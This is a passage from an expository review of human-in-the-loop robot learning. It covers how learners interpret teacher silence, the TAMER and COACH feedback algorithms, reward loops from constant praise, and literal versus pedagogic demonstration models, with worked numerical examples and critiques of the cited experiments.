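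Griffith and colleagues tested the method only with simulated teachers. When 80 per cent of judgements were correct but the learner assumed 55 per cent, it did little better than with no teacher. The method makes no assumption about how often a teacher responds, so silence leaves d unchanged. A different version could count silence as a positive judgement, which would raise an unjudged action from 0.5 to 0.7, or as a negative one, which would lower it to 0.3.

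### The Pac-Man experiment

Cederborg and colleagues asked 26 volunteers to teach a learner to play Pac-Man, in which the player eats pellets in a maze while avoiding a ghost. The volunteers played the game for five minutes and then judged recorded play, pressing one key for "correct action" and another for "bad action". They were silent about 30 per cent of the time.

After a practice video, the researchers assigned the volunteers to two groups of 13. Both groups first judged one video on each of two boards, with no instructions about silence. The researchers then told one group that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it had made no mistake. These teachers were to press "bad" whenever it could have done better, and "correct" only when they were sure it had made the best move. The researchers told the other group that silence would mean Pac-Man could have done better. This group was to press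 "correct" for reasonably good moves, and "bad" only for serious mistakes.

Both groups then judged the same two videos again, mirrored left to right so they looked new. Every teacher thus judged the same moves under both the open instructions and one of the conventions. If the teachers had taught live learners, those with better learners would have judged different moves.

The researchers gave each set of judgements to a new learner, which played 1,000 games. They also tested an oracle, a simulated teacher that knew one winning policy. The scores are averages over all the games, so both faster learning and better final play raise them.

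| Source of judgements | Board 2 | Board 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 426 | 354 |
| Oracle | 444 | 372 |
| People, open instructions | 462 | 413 |
| People, "silence is good" | 447 | 371 |
| People, "silence is bad" | 459 | 410 |

People with open instructions did better than the oracle because they recognised several ways of winning. The oracle sometimes marked a good move as wrong because its policy would have made a different one. SABL and I-SABL have a similar weakness, since they assume each situation has one correct action. That assumption works in the cornfield, but in Pac-Man it would make praise for going left count against an equally good move upwards.

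Telling people that silence was good lowered the scores on both boards, while telling them it was bad made little difference. The drop may have happened because the "silence is good" teachers were told to save praise for the best moves, so they probably stayed silent on many decent moves that they would have praised before. Cederborg and colleagues tested interpretations of silence separately, so the learners behind these scores presumably ignored it and lost that information. Tiredness is unlikely to explain the drop, because both groups judged the mirrored videos last and only one got worse.

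The published confidence intervals understate the uncertainty in these differences. They count every run as an independent sample, but each group had only 13 teachers, and each teacher's judgements trained 30 learners. If all the variation came from differences between teachers, the 39-point gap between the groups on board 3 would be less than two standard errors.

### Why treating silence as approval worked

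Cederborg and colleagues then changed how the learner interpreted silence. With judgements from teachers given the open instructions, counting silence as "good" improved learning on both boards. When teachers had been told that silence would mean "bad", counting it as "good" still worked better than counting it as "bad".

In Pac-Man, the mismatched interpretation of silence did better. This contradicts the survey *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021), which draws from the experiment the common-sense rule that the learner has to match its interpretation to the instructions.

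One explanation is that people naturally use silence to mean approval, and a few sentences of instruction cannot overcome the habit. Cederborg and colleagues give another that does not depend on what the teachers meant. The moves in the videos came from the experimenters' own games and were better than random moves, which almost always get Pac-Man killed, so any rule that makes a beginner copy the videos should help it.

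Suppose a video showed one of four possible moves, the teacher was silent about it, and the learner has no other information. A learner that treats silence as "good" picks that move 32 per cent of the time, while one that treats it as "bad" picks it 17 per cent of the time. The learner that treats silence as "good" is partly imitating the experimenters, whatever the teacher thought of the move.

Cederborg and colleagues checked this by throwing away the human judgements. They trained one learner with every move in the videos labelled good and another with every move labelled bad. The "all good" learner did significantly better, so the quality of the moves alone can produce an advantage for approval. The experiment does not show how much of the advantage in the main result came from the quality of the moves and how much came from what people meant.

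Videos of mostly bad play would help separate the two explanations. If reading silence as approval still worked better there, the case that people use silence to approve would be much stronger. A more direct check would be whether the moves that teachers passed over in silence were better or worse than the rest of the video.

The experiment gives some support to adapting the learner, because a different interpretation of the same key presses improved learning without requiring anything more from the teachers. However, the researchers could see which interpretation worked only because Pac-Man has a score, which a household robot does not have.

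The results are less encouraging for training teachers, since neither set of instructions improved on letting people teach as they liked. But the experiment was a weak test of training because the teachers received a few sentences of instruction, had no practice with the new rules and never saw how their silence affected the learner. The instructions also changed when to praise and blame, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of a convention about silence.

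### Silence from a supervisor

The question of what silence means also arises when a person supervises a robot and steps in only when something goes wrong. *Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) treats both stepping in and staying out as evidence about the robot's behaviour. For someone supervising a car, staying silent is much less work than judging every turn of the wheel. In a driving task, the learner learned to avoid collisions from about one minute of expert control.

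Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, tested whether people approve of a robot's actions when they don't correct them. Sixty people watched a robot arm put coloured shapes into matching holes, and could take hold of the arm to correct it. Without correction, the arm would have succeeded in 25 per cent of attempts for half the participants and 75 per cent for the rest. According to the paper, people failed to correct 11 per cent of the less competent robot's failures and 3 per cent of the more competent robot's. They also made more unnecessary corrections to the more competent robot. Wang and colleagues suggest that people hold a good robot to a higher standard and give a poor one the benefit of the doubt.

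The published figures are inconsistent, though. If a robot fails 75 per cent of the time and people miss 11 per cent of those failures, about a quarter of the attempts they leave uncorrected should be failures, but the paper reports 4 per cent. The figures fit much better if the labels of the two robots are swapped, which would mean that people missed more of the competent robot's failures, as the researchers originally predicted. The direction of the effect is therefore doubtful. The evidence that competence changes the meaning of silence is stronger. This is a problem for any learner that improves during training, because the meaning of its teacher's silence may change as it improves.

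Silence may also be very weak evidence about any single action. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot on three tasks. On average, the robot's latest action was about as good when people intervened as when they did not. The difference was that the robot had stopped making progress over the steps before an intervention. A supervisor may therefore stay silent during a poor action because the robot still seems to be making progress, then interrupt a reasonable one because the robot has been stuck for a while.

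SABL's table of probabilities cannot represent such a person, because it makes silence depend only on the latest action. Teegavarapu and colleagues instead model the probability of an intervention as high when progress over the last several steps falls below a threshold, and low otherwise. They ranked six learning algorithms using supervisors simulated with this model, and the ranking exactly matched the one from real people. But six algorithms are a small test, and the researchers had tuned the model to human data.

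Even a correct interpretation of silence can leave the task unclear. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) gives the example of a spacecraft whose supervisor presses stop if it descends too fast near the ground. A learner that tries only to avoid being stopped can land gently or stay away from the ground altogether, and the learner in their experiment stayed away. If the supervisor objected to every departure from the best policy, only that policy would avoid interventions, but a supervisor who objects only to obvious danger rules out very few policies.

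Pronovost and colleagues' remedy is to penalise the learner for interventions and for moving away from the policy it had before training. When that policy contains some idea of how to land, the lander completes the task. Silence then means that the robot may carry on, and the goal comes from the original policy. The method helps less when the original policy contains little useful information about the task.

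### The price of each convention

A new teacher can use I-SABL without learning a convention, but has to give enough explicit feedback for the learner to discover the teacher's own. That would have been difficult in LambdaMOO, where Cobot received about one reward or punishment for every 20 actions. Much of the silence there probably came from people who were chatting about something else. In *Teaching is a Process*, some participants were silent because they were holding back help so that the robot could work things out. A learner could treat all of these people as inactive and ignore their silence, but it would then learn more slowly.

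The designer has more work to do for each new task. I-SABL requires a manageable list of actions or policies to compare, and a task with several good answers requires a different model from the one used for the cornfield task. The chance that an action is good when the teacher doesn't comment on it also depends on how well the robot already performs, so the designer cannot simply reuse an interpretation of silence that worked for a competent robot on one that is still moving at random.

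An instruction such as "say nothing if it's fine" takes seconds to give and requires no data about the teacher. But every teacher has to remember it, and it has to match the algorithm. If a robot's learning algorithm counts silence as approval and a software update replaces it with one that ignores silence, the owner may keep approving silently, and the robot will learn nothing from that approval.

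## Feedback that depends on how well the learner is doing: TAMER and COACH

A dog owner wants her dog to walk along the garden path into the house without trampling the flowerbeds, so she gives him a biscuit for every step towards the door. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, use this example to distinguish two theories of how people teach. If the biscuit is reinforcement, the owner expects the dog to do whatever earns the most biscuits. If she is using it to communicate, she is telling him that the step was right and expects him to work out what she wants.

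The theories make the same prediction when Fido only has to press a lever once, but not when he can retrace his steps. Suppose every step forward earns one biscuit, a step back earns nothing, and entering the house ends the lesson. Fido is one step from the door. Going in is worth 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, stepping back and forward for ever is worth

0 + 0.9 + 0 + 0.9³ + … = 0.9 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 4.7

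A dog that maximises biscuits will therefore pace up and down outside the door. The owner can break this loop by making the house worth more than 4.7 biscuits, or by punishing each step back with a penalty of more than about 0.7 biscuits. A dog that treats biscuits as messages walks straight in. So people who teach by reinforcement should avoid creating such loops, or at least remove them once the learner starts to exploit them.

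### What people did about the loop

Ho and colleagues turned the garden into a grid of nine tiles, with the path running up the left side and along the top to the house. The other four tiles were flowerbeds. In the first experiment, 39 people watched 24 different dogs take one step each, which covered every possible move. They responded on a slider that ran from −1 (a mild electric shock) to +1 (treats), with scolding, doing nothing and praise in between.

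The researchers then added up the feedback around possible loops. One loop follows the path almost to the house, cuts down through the flowerbeds and returns to the start. It earned an average of +1.20, because the rewards for correct steps outweighed the punishments for entering the flowerbeds. Thirty-six of the 39 people created at least one loop that the dog would gain from repeating, judging by their own answers about which combinations of reward and punishment a dog would accept. One group of 15 mostly rewarded correct steps and punished wrong ones. Another group of 16 rewarded any step onto the path, even one leading away from the house, which makes pacing back and forth even more rewarding. In an earlier report of the experiment, Ho, Littman and colleagues' *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, only one participant's feedback fitted the reinforcement theory.

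These people never saw the same dog twice, so they had no chance to withdraw a reward once a dog had learned. In the second experiment, each person taught one dog, which the researchers had programmed to improve whatever feedback it received. After two perfect days, the dog walked the loop and earned +0.67 on average. When a new group saw seven perfect days instead, the loop earned +0.19, which was not significantly different from zero. People still rewarded the correct steps, but less than before. That decline is hard to reconcile with the simplest communication theory too, since a correct step is just as correct on the seventh day as on the first.

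In the third set of experiments, 540 people taught learners that did respond to them. Four of the six learning algorithms maximised reward, and the other two treated feedback as evidence about the policy the teacher had in mind, much as SABL does. All six learned to stay on the path, but only the two that treated feedback as evidence reliably went into the house. People did not reduce their rewards for the early steps when a learner exploited those rewards, and the algorithms that were better at maximising reward were generally harder to teach. The results were similar when the learner was a cartoon four-year-old who had to keep his muddy feet off a carpet.

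The reward-maximising learners could be taught. A simulated teacher succeeded with all six algorithms by punishing steps backwards or into the flowerbeds and saving a large reward for the house. Ho and colleagues did not explain this strategy to their participants, who had only ten short game days to discover it. The experiments are strong evidence about how untrained people teach, but they do not show that people couldn't learn to use incentives.

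An owner will want a robot to keep doing what it was taught after the training ends, which is also a reason to prefer a learner that treats feedback as communication. *Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) describes a student whose mentor praises short, clear sentences. The student keeps writing them after graduating, when the mentor no longer reads his work. A learner that wrote clearly only to earn praise should eventually stop.

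### TAMER: predicting the teacher's feedback

Knox and Stone's TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), which dates from 2008, avoids the loop by looking only one step ahead. It learns a function H(s, a) that predicts the feedback for taking action a in state s, and picks the action with the highest prediction. In its simplest form, each piece of feedback f moves the prediction part of the way towards it:

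H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α × (f − H(s, a))

where α is the learning rate. Outside the door, TAMER predicts 1 for going in and 0 for stepping back, so it goes in. It never adds up the biscuits it could collect later because, as Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) explain in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, it expects the teacher to have taken the long-term consequences into account already. If the owner rewards only the final step, TAMER has nothing to guide it on the earlier tiles.

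TAMER also assumes that feedback depends on the state and the action, not on how well the learner is doing. Suppose the owner gives feedback of 1 for a correct step on Monday, but 0.4 for the same step on Friday because Fido now gets it right every time. TAMER lowers the feedback it predicts for that step, and if it now predicts more for another action, it switches to that action.

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, produced this failure on a real robot. They used a rapid burst of rewards to teach it to stay still when it saw a pink ball, then taught it to move forward when it saw a cylinder. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed still. They rewarded it once for this, and it moved forward. The reward acted as a punishment because it was smaller than TAMER had learned to predict. Suppose TAMER had predicted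 3 for staying and 2.5 for moving. With α = 0.5, a reward of 1 lowers the prediction for staying to 2, so the robot now moves.

### The same step after a different history

MacGlashan and colleagues tested TAMER's assumption by asking people on Mechanical Turk to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow tile quickly without crossing green ones. "Bad" dogs walked straight across the green, "good" dogs took the shortest route that avoided it, and "alright" dogs avoided it but took a longer route. Each participant saw one kind of dog for two rounds. In the third round, every dog behaved like an "alright" dog.

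In that third round, people praised the first step when it improved on the dog's earlier behavior and punished it otherwise. On a scale from −50 to 50, their feedback averaged +9.8 when the dog had been bad, −18.3 when it had been alright and −10.8 when it had been good. If feedback depended only on the action, these averages should have been about the same.

MacGlashan and colleagues propose that feedback estimates the advantage of an action, which measures how much better it is than the learner's usual behaviour:

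A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a now and then behaving as usual. V(s) is the average of Q(s, a) over the learner's possible actions, weighted by how often it chooses each one. Suppose crossing the green is worth 0, the longer way round 6 and the shortest permitted route 10. Each dog takes its usual route 90 per cent of the time and each of the other two routes 5 per cent. The table compares the resulting advantages with the feedback people gave. The two columns use different scales, so only the signs and the order are comparable.

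| Dog's history | Value of its usual behaviour | Advantage of the longer way round | Average feedback from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 0.8 | +5.2 | +9.8 |
| Alright | 5.9 | +0.1 | −18.3 |
| Good | 9.3 | −3.3 | −10.8 |

The advantage has the right sign for the bad and good dogs. For the alright dog, it predicts almost no feedback, but people gave clear punishment. They also did not punish the good dog's decline significantly more than the alright dog's usual behaviour. The experiment shows that feedback depends on the learner's history, but not that it equals the advantage. People may have held every dog to the same standard and made an exception for one that had just improved.

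*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 review, nevertheless describes the result as a general fact about trainers, who "assess improvement relative to the learner's current behaviour". The evidence for this claim is one step in a small grid, and the 2017 paper does not state how many people took part. Ho and colleagues' second experiment gives it some further support, because people's rewards declined as the dog kept performing well. Their ratings of the dog's ability had an average correlation of 0.95 with its true ability, so people can at least judge how well a learner is doing.

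### COACH: using feedback to change the policy directly

MacGlashan and colleagues built the advantage into an algorithm called COACH, short for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans. An actor-critic algorithm normally has two parts. The actor holds the policy, and the critic estimates whether each step went better or worse than expected. In COACH, the teacher takes the critic's place. After feedback f, the learner changes the policy's adjustable numbers, θ, by

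Δθ = α × f × ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

Here π(s, a) is the probability of choosing action a in state s, and ∇π(s, a) is the change in θ that would raise that probability fastest. Dividing by π(s, a) compensates for the learner trying unlikely actions less often.

Suppose the laundry robot can go around the rug or across it. Both actions start with a score of 0, and the robot converts scores into probabilities with the same exponential formula as the Boltzmann teacher, so each has a probability of 50 per cent. The robot goes around, the owner gives +1, and α is 0.5. The score for going around rises by 0.5 × 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25, and the score for crossing falls by 0.25. The robot will now go around 62 per cent of the time. Feedback of −1 would have reduced this to 38 per cent, and no feedback would have left it at 50 per cent.

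If people's feedback follows the advantage, their praise should fade as the learner improves. In the example with three routes, the shortest permitted route has an advantage of 9.2 for the bad dog and 0.7 for the good one. For a dog that always takes it, the advantage is zero, because the route is no better than what the dog usually does. MacGlashan and colleagues also use the advantage to explain why a trainer might praise a mediocre action at first and punish it later. The longer way round, for example, is better than the bad dog's usual behavior but worse than the good dog's.

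The advantage also gives silence a natural meaning, which is that the learner should carry on as it is. COACH makes no change after silence, so a teacher can stop praising without the robot forgetting what it has learned. Even weak praise makes an action more likely. But the reward-focused teachers in Loftin and colleagues' studies used silence to mean "wrong". COACH learns nothing from their silence, so a mistake becomes less likely only when the teacher praises something else.

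Teachers can't respond to every step, so COACH can also keep an eligibility trace, a fading record of recent actions that lets feedback change earlier choices. A number λ between 0 and 1 sets how slowly the record fades. At λ = 0, feedback affects only one action. At λ = 0.9, it also affects the action before that one at 90 per cent strength, the one before that at 81 per cent, and so on.

The trace can bring Fido's loop back. With λ = 0.9, a step back from the door gets credit for 0.9 of the next biscuit, 0.9³ of the one after that, and so on, for the same total of 4.7 as before. Constant praise for correct steps would therefore push COACH towards pacing. True advantage feedback avoids this because the advantages of the learner's own future actions average out to zero. People's praise falls between these two. In Ho and colleagues' experiment, it was still clearly positive after seven perfect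 days.

### When feedback follows another algorithm's assumption

MacGlashan and colleagues compared Q-learning, TAMER and COACH in a simulated grid of 40 tiles, where the learner had to reach a goal while avoiding a row of penalised tiles. They tested each algorithm separately with three kinds of feedback and ran each combination 99 times. Task rewards were +5 at the goal, −1 on a penalised tile and 0 elsewhere. Action feedback kept those values and added +1 for each correct move. Improvement feedback was the exact advantage of each action.

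| Feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task rewards | Learned well | Could fail to learn | Poor at λ = 0, reasonable at λ = 0.9 |
| Action feedback | Did badly, because it avoided finishing | Slightly better than COACH | Good |
| Improvement feedback | Struggled; 14% of runs still did badly after 100 episodes | Very poor at first; 29% of runs never improved | Best |

COACH performed better with the kind of feedback TAMER was designed for than TAMER did with the kind COACH was designed for. However, the simulated teacher calculated the advantage from the learner's actual policy, and a person would have to estimate that policy by watching. The main comparison also used COACH without a longer trace. MacGlashan and colleagues tried a long trace (λ = 0.9) only with task rewards, so they did not test a long trace with steady praise, the combination most likely to produce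 a loop.

The version of TAMER in the simulation is also questionable. According to the paper, it adds α × f to its estimate after each piece of feedback, which produces a running total instead of a prediction. If the simulation used that rule, its results are weak evidence about the TAMER that ran on the robot, and a weak reward could not have made the simulated TAMER unlearn an action.

Shah and colleagues found a different weakness in COACH, which is that it does not discount later rewards, even if the teacher cares mainly about the near future. Suppose one route gives a reward of 4 and then 10, while another gives 10 immediately. With a discount factor of 0.5, the first is worth 9 and the second 10, but COACH will favour the first. Their variant, E-COACH, applies the discount. They prove that it converges when the feedback is a reward, an advantage, or a score of 1 for a correct action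 and 0 for a wrong one.

The proof for verdicts assumes that a learner that always acts correctly keeps earning 1 forever. Fido's lesson ends at the house, so the proof does not rule out a loop there. E-COACH and Q-learning both did well with all three kinds of feedback in Shah and colleagues' simulated grid, so loops are not inevitable. But Q-learning's failure with action feedback in the earlier simulation shows that they are a risk. In Shah and colleagues' grid, TAMER did badly with rewards and had difficulty with advantages.

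### Training a real robot

MacGlashan and colleagues also tried COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. The robot chose one of five movements every 33 milliseconds, and the trainer used a games controller to give feedback of −1, +1 or +4. COACH learned five behaviours, each in under two minutes, including checking that it worked. TAMER learned three of them: following a ball, hiding from it, and approaching it when far away but backing off when near.

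TAMER failed on the two behaviours that the trainer taught in parts. In one of them, the trainer taught the robot to approach a ball and then turn away from it, and then did the same with a cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot trained with COACH went back and forth between them, but with TAMER it had forgotten some of what it had learned about the ball and drifted off course.

For the other, the trainer first taught the robot to follow the ball, used the ball to lead it to the cylinder, and then sent +4. COACH used λ = 0.9999 for this signal. At 33 milliseconds per step, the credit given to past actions took nearly four minutes to fade by half, so one press could reinforce the whole journey. For +1 and −1, λ was 0.95, and the credit faded by half in less than half a second. TAMER spread each signal only over actions from 0.2 to 0.8 seconds earlier, to allow for human reaction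 time, so it could not reinforce the whole journey.

The trainer was one of the paper's co-authors, who deliberately varied the strength of the praise and gave less of it as the robot improved. COACH was designed for this kind of feedback, and weaker praise can make TAMER forget. The demonstration shows that COACH can learn quickly from a noisy camera image when the teacher understands the algorithm, but not that an ordinary owner would do better with COACH than with TAMER.

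### Deep COACH

COACH's policy on the TurtleBot depended on hand-designed image features. Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, replaced these with a neural network and tested the result, Deep COACH, in Minecraft. The network first learned to compress 10,000 images from the game without human feedback. The trainer's feedback then adjusted only the final layers, which choose the actions.

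Deep COACH stores short stretches of behaviour that end with a piece of feedback, and learns from them repeatedly. It always takes the most probable action, so that the trainer sees consistent behaviour. It also keeps the actions' probabilities close to equal, so that a few pieces of feedback can change which action is most probable. Otherwise, trainers might have to repeat their feedback many times before seeing any effect, and might give up.

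Two of the paper's authors trained the learners. The first task was to reach a gold block in the middle of a room, and the second was to patrol the edge of the room clockwise. Deep COACH learned each task in 10 to 15 minutes from fewer than 100 pieces of feedback. Deep TAMER, the neural-network version of TAMER, also learned to reach the block, but it stopped frequently while patrolling and sometimes permanently forgot what it had learned. Deep COACH had lapses too, but usually recovered. The original COACH did poorly on both tasks. These results come from five runs of the first task and three of the second.

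Deep COACH's developers gave less feedback as it improved, which they present as a sign that feedback depends on the learner's policy. But they knew how the algorithm worked and had built it on that idea, so their behavior is weak evidence of how other people give feedback.

Reusing old feedback also fits badly with COACH's theory that feedback depends on how well the learner is doing. Praise for taking the longer route may have been correct when the dog was performing badly, but it is wrong once the dog performs well. Deep COACH corrects for changes in how likely it is to take each action, but it cannot update the teacher's old judgement. The problem should grow as the learner improves, because the store of past feedback has no size limit.

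### Ordinary teachers and the cost of switching

The direct comparisons between TAMER and COACH described here used simulated feedback or trainers who had helped design COACH or Deep COACH. Arumugam and colleagues left a study with non-expert trainers to future work and said it should measure both each algorithm's performance and how easy and satisfying it is to teach.

Neither algorithm needs data about a new teacher before training starts, so both are easy to try. However, Arumugam and colleagues note that the allowance for reaction time depends on the trainer and the task, and a robot that acts many times a second may attribute feedback to the wrong action if the allowance is wrong. A new task may also need new image features or another round of training on unlabelled images.

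Habits that a teacher learns for one algorithm could cause problems with another. An owner who has learned to save her praise for the end of a task, as Q-learning requires, would give TAMER too little information about the earlier steps. If she learns to praise every correct step at full strength for TAMER, that habit could lead a COACH robot with a long trace into a loop. And if she lets her praise fade because her COACH robot is doing well, a later switch to TAMER could make the robot unlearn what she taught it.

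## Demonstrations chosen to inform: the literal robot and the pedagogic robot

*Showing versus doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes doing a task, as a literal teacher would, from showing someone how to do it, as a pedagogic teacher would. In its example, someone cooking chicken for dinner washes their hands and carries on, but with a beginner watching, they might wash them in plain view so that the beginner learns to keep raw chicken away from other food.

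Inverse reinforcement learning, the standard way to learn from demonstrations, looks for a reward function that would make the demonstrated behaviour a good choice. It usually assumes a literal teacher, who is only trying to do the task well. If people demonstrate differently when they teach, that assumption fails, and a robot that expected teaching could learn more from the same demonstration. But it could also infer hints that the person never intended.

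### How people demonstrate when they teach

Ho and colleagues had 59 people move through an online grid with three possible goals. Some earned a bonus for reaching the correct goal, while others earned one that depended on how well a partner did after watching them. To reach the goal in the top right corner, a player could go right and then up, or up and then right. Someone who goes right first might be heading for the goal in the bottom right corner, so going up first is more informative. On average, the teaching group took the more informative route in 1.82 of three attempts at each such goal, compared with 1.05 for the other group. They did this even though every route revealed the goal by the time it ended.

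Another 58 people crossed a grid of coloured tiles, earning ten points for reaching the goal. Each of three colours (orange, purple and cyan) could be safe or carry a two-point penalty, which makes eight possible reward functions. Participants knew which colours were safe. Those who were only doing the task took efficient routes. Those who were teaching also earned the points another person would win on a different grid after watching them, and they wandered over several safe colours or stepped back and forth between them. They returned to a tile already visited 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for the others. The detours did not reduce their winnings because safe tiles carried no penalty. People may be less willing to teach this way when detours take time.

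Ho and colleagues then gave both sets of demonstrations to a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm. It recovered the true reward function better from the teaching demonstrations, even though it did not model teaching. A robot with a richer teacher model therefore has to do better than a simple robot that already benefits from people's efforts to teach.

### From the literal teacher to the pedagogic robot

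Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, define two teachers and two robots, each in terms of the one before. In the simplest version, r is a reward function, d is a demonstration, and r(d) is the reward that d earns:

- Literal teacher, H0: P(d | r) ∝ exp(r(d))
- Literal robot, R0: P(r | d) ∝ the probability that H0 would give d if she wanted r
- Pedagogic teacher, H1: P(d | r) ∝ the belief in r that R0 would have after seeing d
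- Pedagogic robot, R1: P(r | d) ∝ the probability that H1 would give d if she wanted r

Both robots use Bayes' rule and start with equal belief in every reward function. They differ only in their teacher model.

Suppose a robot has to learn whether it may walk on the grass. It knows that the pavement is always allowed, and it assigns a probability of one half to the grass being forbidden. Its owner then walks along the pavement once.

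If the grass is allowed, a literal owner has no reason to prefer either surface, so she takes the pavement half the time. If the grass is forbidden, she always takes the pavement. When the literal robot sees her take it, its belief in "grass forbidden" therefore rises to 1 / (1 + ½) = 2/3. A pedagogic owner would always walk on the grass if it were allowed, because that would show the robot that it is. When the pedagogic robot sees her take the pavement, its belief in "grass forbidden" therefore rises to 1.

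If the owner is literal, the pedagogic robot may become certain of something false, with no doubt left to make it check. A literal robot with a pedagogic owner learns less than it could have, but its belief still moves toward the truth.

The pedagogic robot becomes certain only if the owner always chooses the most informative path. Under the proportional rule for H1, she would walk on permitted grass three quarters of the time, and seeing her on the pavement would raise the robot's belief to 80 per cent. Repeating the reasoning, with a teacher who plans for the pedagogic robot and a robot that expects this, would raise it to 86 per cent.

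### Why the literal robot makes the safer mistake

Milli and Dragan ask which mismatch is worse: a pedagogic robot with a literal teacher, or a literal robot with a pedagogic teacher. They write U(H, R) for a payoff that the teacher and the robot share. It could measure how well the robot does the task or how accurately it infers the reward function. For any such payoff, they prove that

U(H1, R1) ≥ U(H1, R0) ≥ U(H0, R0) ≥ U(H0, R1)

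The pedagogic robot does at least as well as the literal robot with a pedagogic teacher, U(H1, R1) ≥ U(H1, R0), because it is by definition the best response to her. This assumes that its model of her is exactly right.

The pedagogic teacher improves on literal behaviour when her learner is the literal robot, so U(H1, R0) ≥ U(H0, R0). She can teach clumsily, but the pair must do no worse than if she had simply done the task.

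The literal robot is the best response to the literal teacher, so it does at least as well with that teacher as the pedagogic robot does, or U(H0, R0) ≥ U(H0, R1). This is guaranteed only if the literal robot's model of the teacher is exactly right.

To illustrate the ranking with numbers, suppose the robot in the grass example has to run an errand. Crossing the grass saves ten minutes if it is allowed but does serious damage if not. The robot can ask the owner first, which takes two minutes. After seeing the owner on the pavement, the literal robot still gives "allowed" a probability of one third. It therefore asks, because asking saves an expected 10/3 − 2, or about 1.3, minutes compared with going round. The pedagogic robot is certain that crossing is not allowed, so it goes round without asking. If the owner walked on the grass, both robots cross it.

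| Owner and robot | Minutes saved if grass is allowed | Minutes saved if grass is forbidden | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic owner, pedagogic robot | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Pedagogic owner, literal robot | 10 | −2 | 4 |
| Literal owner, literal robot | 9 | −2 | 3.5 |
| Literal owner, pedagogic robot | 5 | 0 | 2.5 |

The theorem compares the two mistakes but not how often each will happen. It makes the literal robot the safer choice for someone who knows nothing about the owners. But in this example, a manufacturer who expects more than half of owners to be pedagogic should still build the pedagogic robot, because it gains a minute with each pedagogic owner and loses a minute with each literal one.

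### The test on people's demonstrations

Milli and Dragan tested the ranking on the demonstrations from Ho and colleagues' coloured-tile experiment, which had 60 participants. Each robot watched a demonstration and guessed the most probable of the eight reward functions. The model of the pedagogic teacher came from Ho, Littman and colleagues' *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*. At each step, this teacher values the points she earns plus a bonus for any increase in the literal robot's belief in the true reward function. Milli and Dragan kept the settings that had best matched people's demonstrations, which should have helped the pedagogic robot.

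As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot was significantly less accurate with literal people than the literal robot was with people who were teaching. But the literal robot was also slightly more accurate than the pedagogic robot when people were trying to teach, which is the case the pedagogic robot was built for. That difference was not significant, so we cannot conclude that the literal robot is better with such people, but there was no sign of the advantage expected from the pedagogic robot's richer model.

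When Milli and Dragan replaced the human teachers with simulated ones that followed the pedagogic model exactly, the pedagogic robot did better than the literal one. Its poorer performance with real demonstrations must therefore come from differences between people and the model.

All these participants thought they were teaching another person. They might have taught a robot more plainly, or not expected it to take a hint from someone stepping back and forth between two tiles. They also received no response to their demonstrations. Someone teaching a robot at home would see what it did next and could correct a misunderstanding.

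### People who teach only some of the time

Milli and Dragan suspected that some people in the teaching group had been literal, so they checked which model fitted each person better. The literal model was the better fit for 89.7 per cent of the people who were only doing the task, but the pedagogic model was the better fit for just 70.0 per cent of those teaching. In a simulation where 70 per cent of teachers followed the pedagogic model and the rest were literal, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90 per cent, while the literal robot's hardly changed.

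They also tried a model in which a person switches between the two styles from step to step, acting pedagogically with probability α. The value of α that best fitted the group as a whole was 0.5. When every simulated teacher had that value, the pedagogic robot was right 97 per cent of the time. When each had the value that best fitted one of the real people, accuracy fell to 90 per cent again, so the variation between people lowered accuracy more than the average amount of literal behaviour did.

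This explains only part of the result. A drop of about ten percentage points would still have left the pedagogic robot ahead of the literal one, but with real people it was not ahead. Milli and Dragan conclude that people also depart from the model in ways nobody has identified, and that the literal robot is more robust to these departures.

Even with α = 0.01 or 0.99, the mixed model described the teaching group far better than either pure model did. The probability of a whole demonstration is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so one step to which a model assigns almost no probability ruins the fit, and a small share of the other model prevents this. A single odd step could also make the pedagogic robot reject the true reward function. This was probably not the robot's main problem, though, because its accuracy with real people did not improve when Milli and Dragan gave it the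 mixed model.

### Better predictions, worse inferences

Milli and Dragan explain that a more accurate model of people can fail to help the robot understand them, because predicting what someone will do from their goal is a different task from working out their goal from what they did. Their example has two goals, A and B, three possible demonstrations and nine observations. The models' columns give the probability of each demonstration under goal A and then under goal B.

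| Demonstration | Seen with goal A | Seen with goal B | Model 1 (A, B) | Model 2 (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 2 times | 0 times | 2/3, 0 | 2/3, 0 |
| x2 | 1 time | 2 times | 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3, 2/3 |
| x3 | 0 times | 4 times | 0, 2/3 | 0, 1/3 |

Model 1 matches the observed frequencies exactly. It assigns the nine demonstrations a probability of (2/3)⁶(1/3)³, four times the (2/3)⁴(1/3)⁵ that Model 2 assigns.

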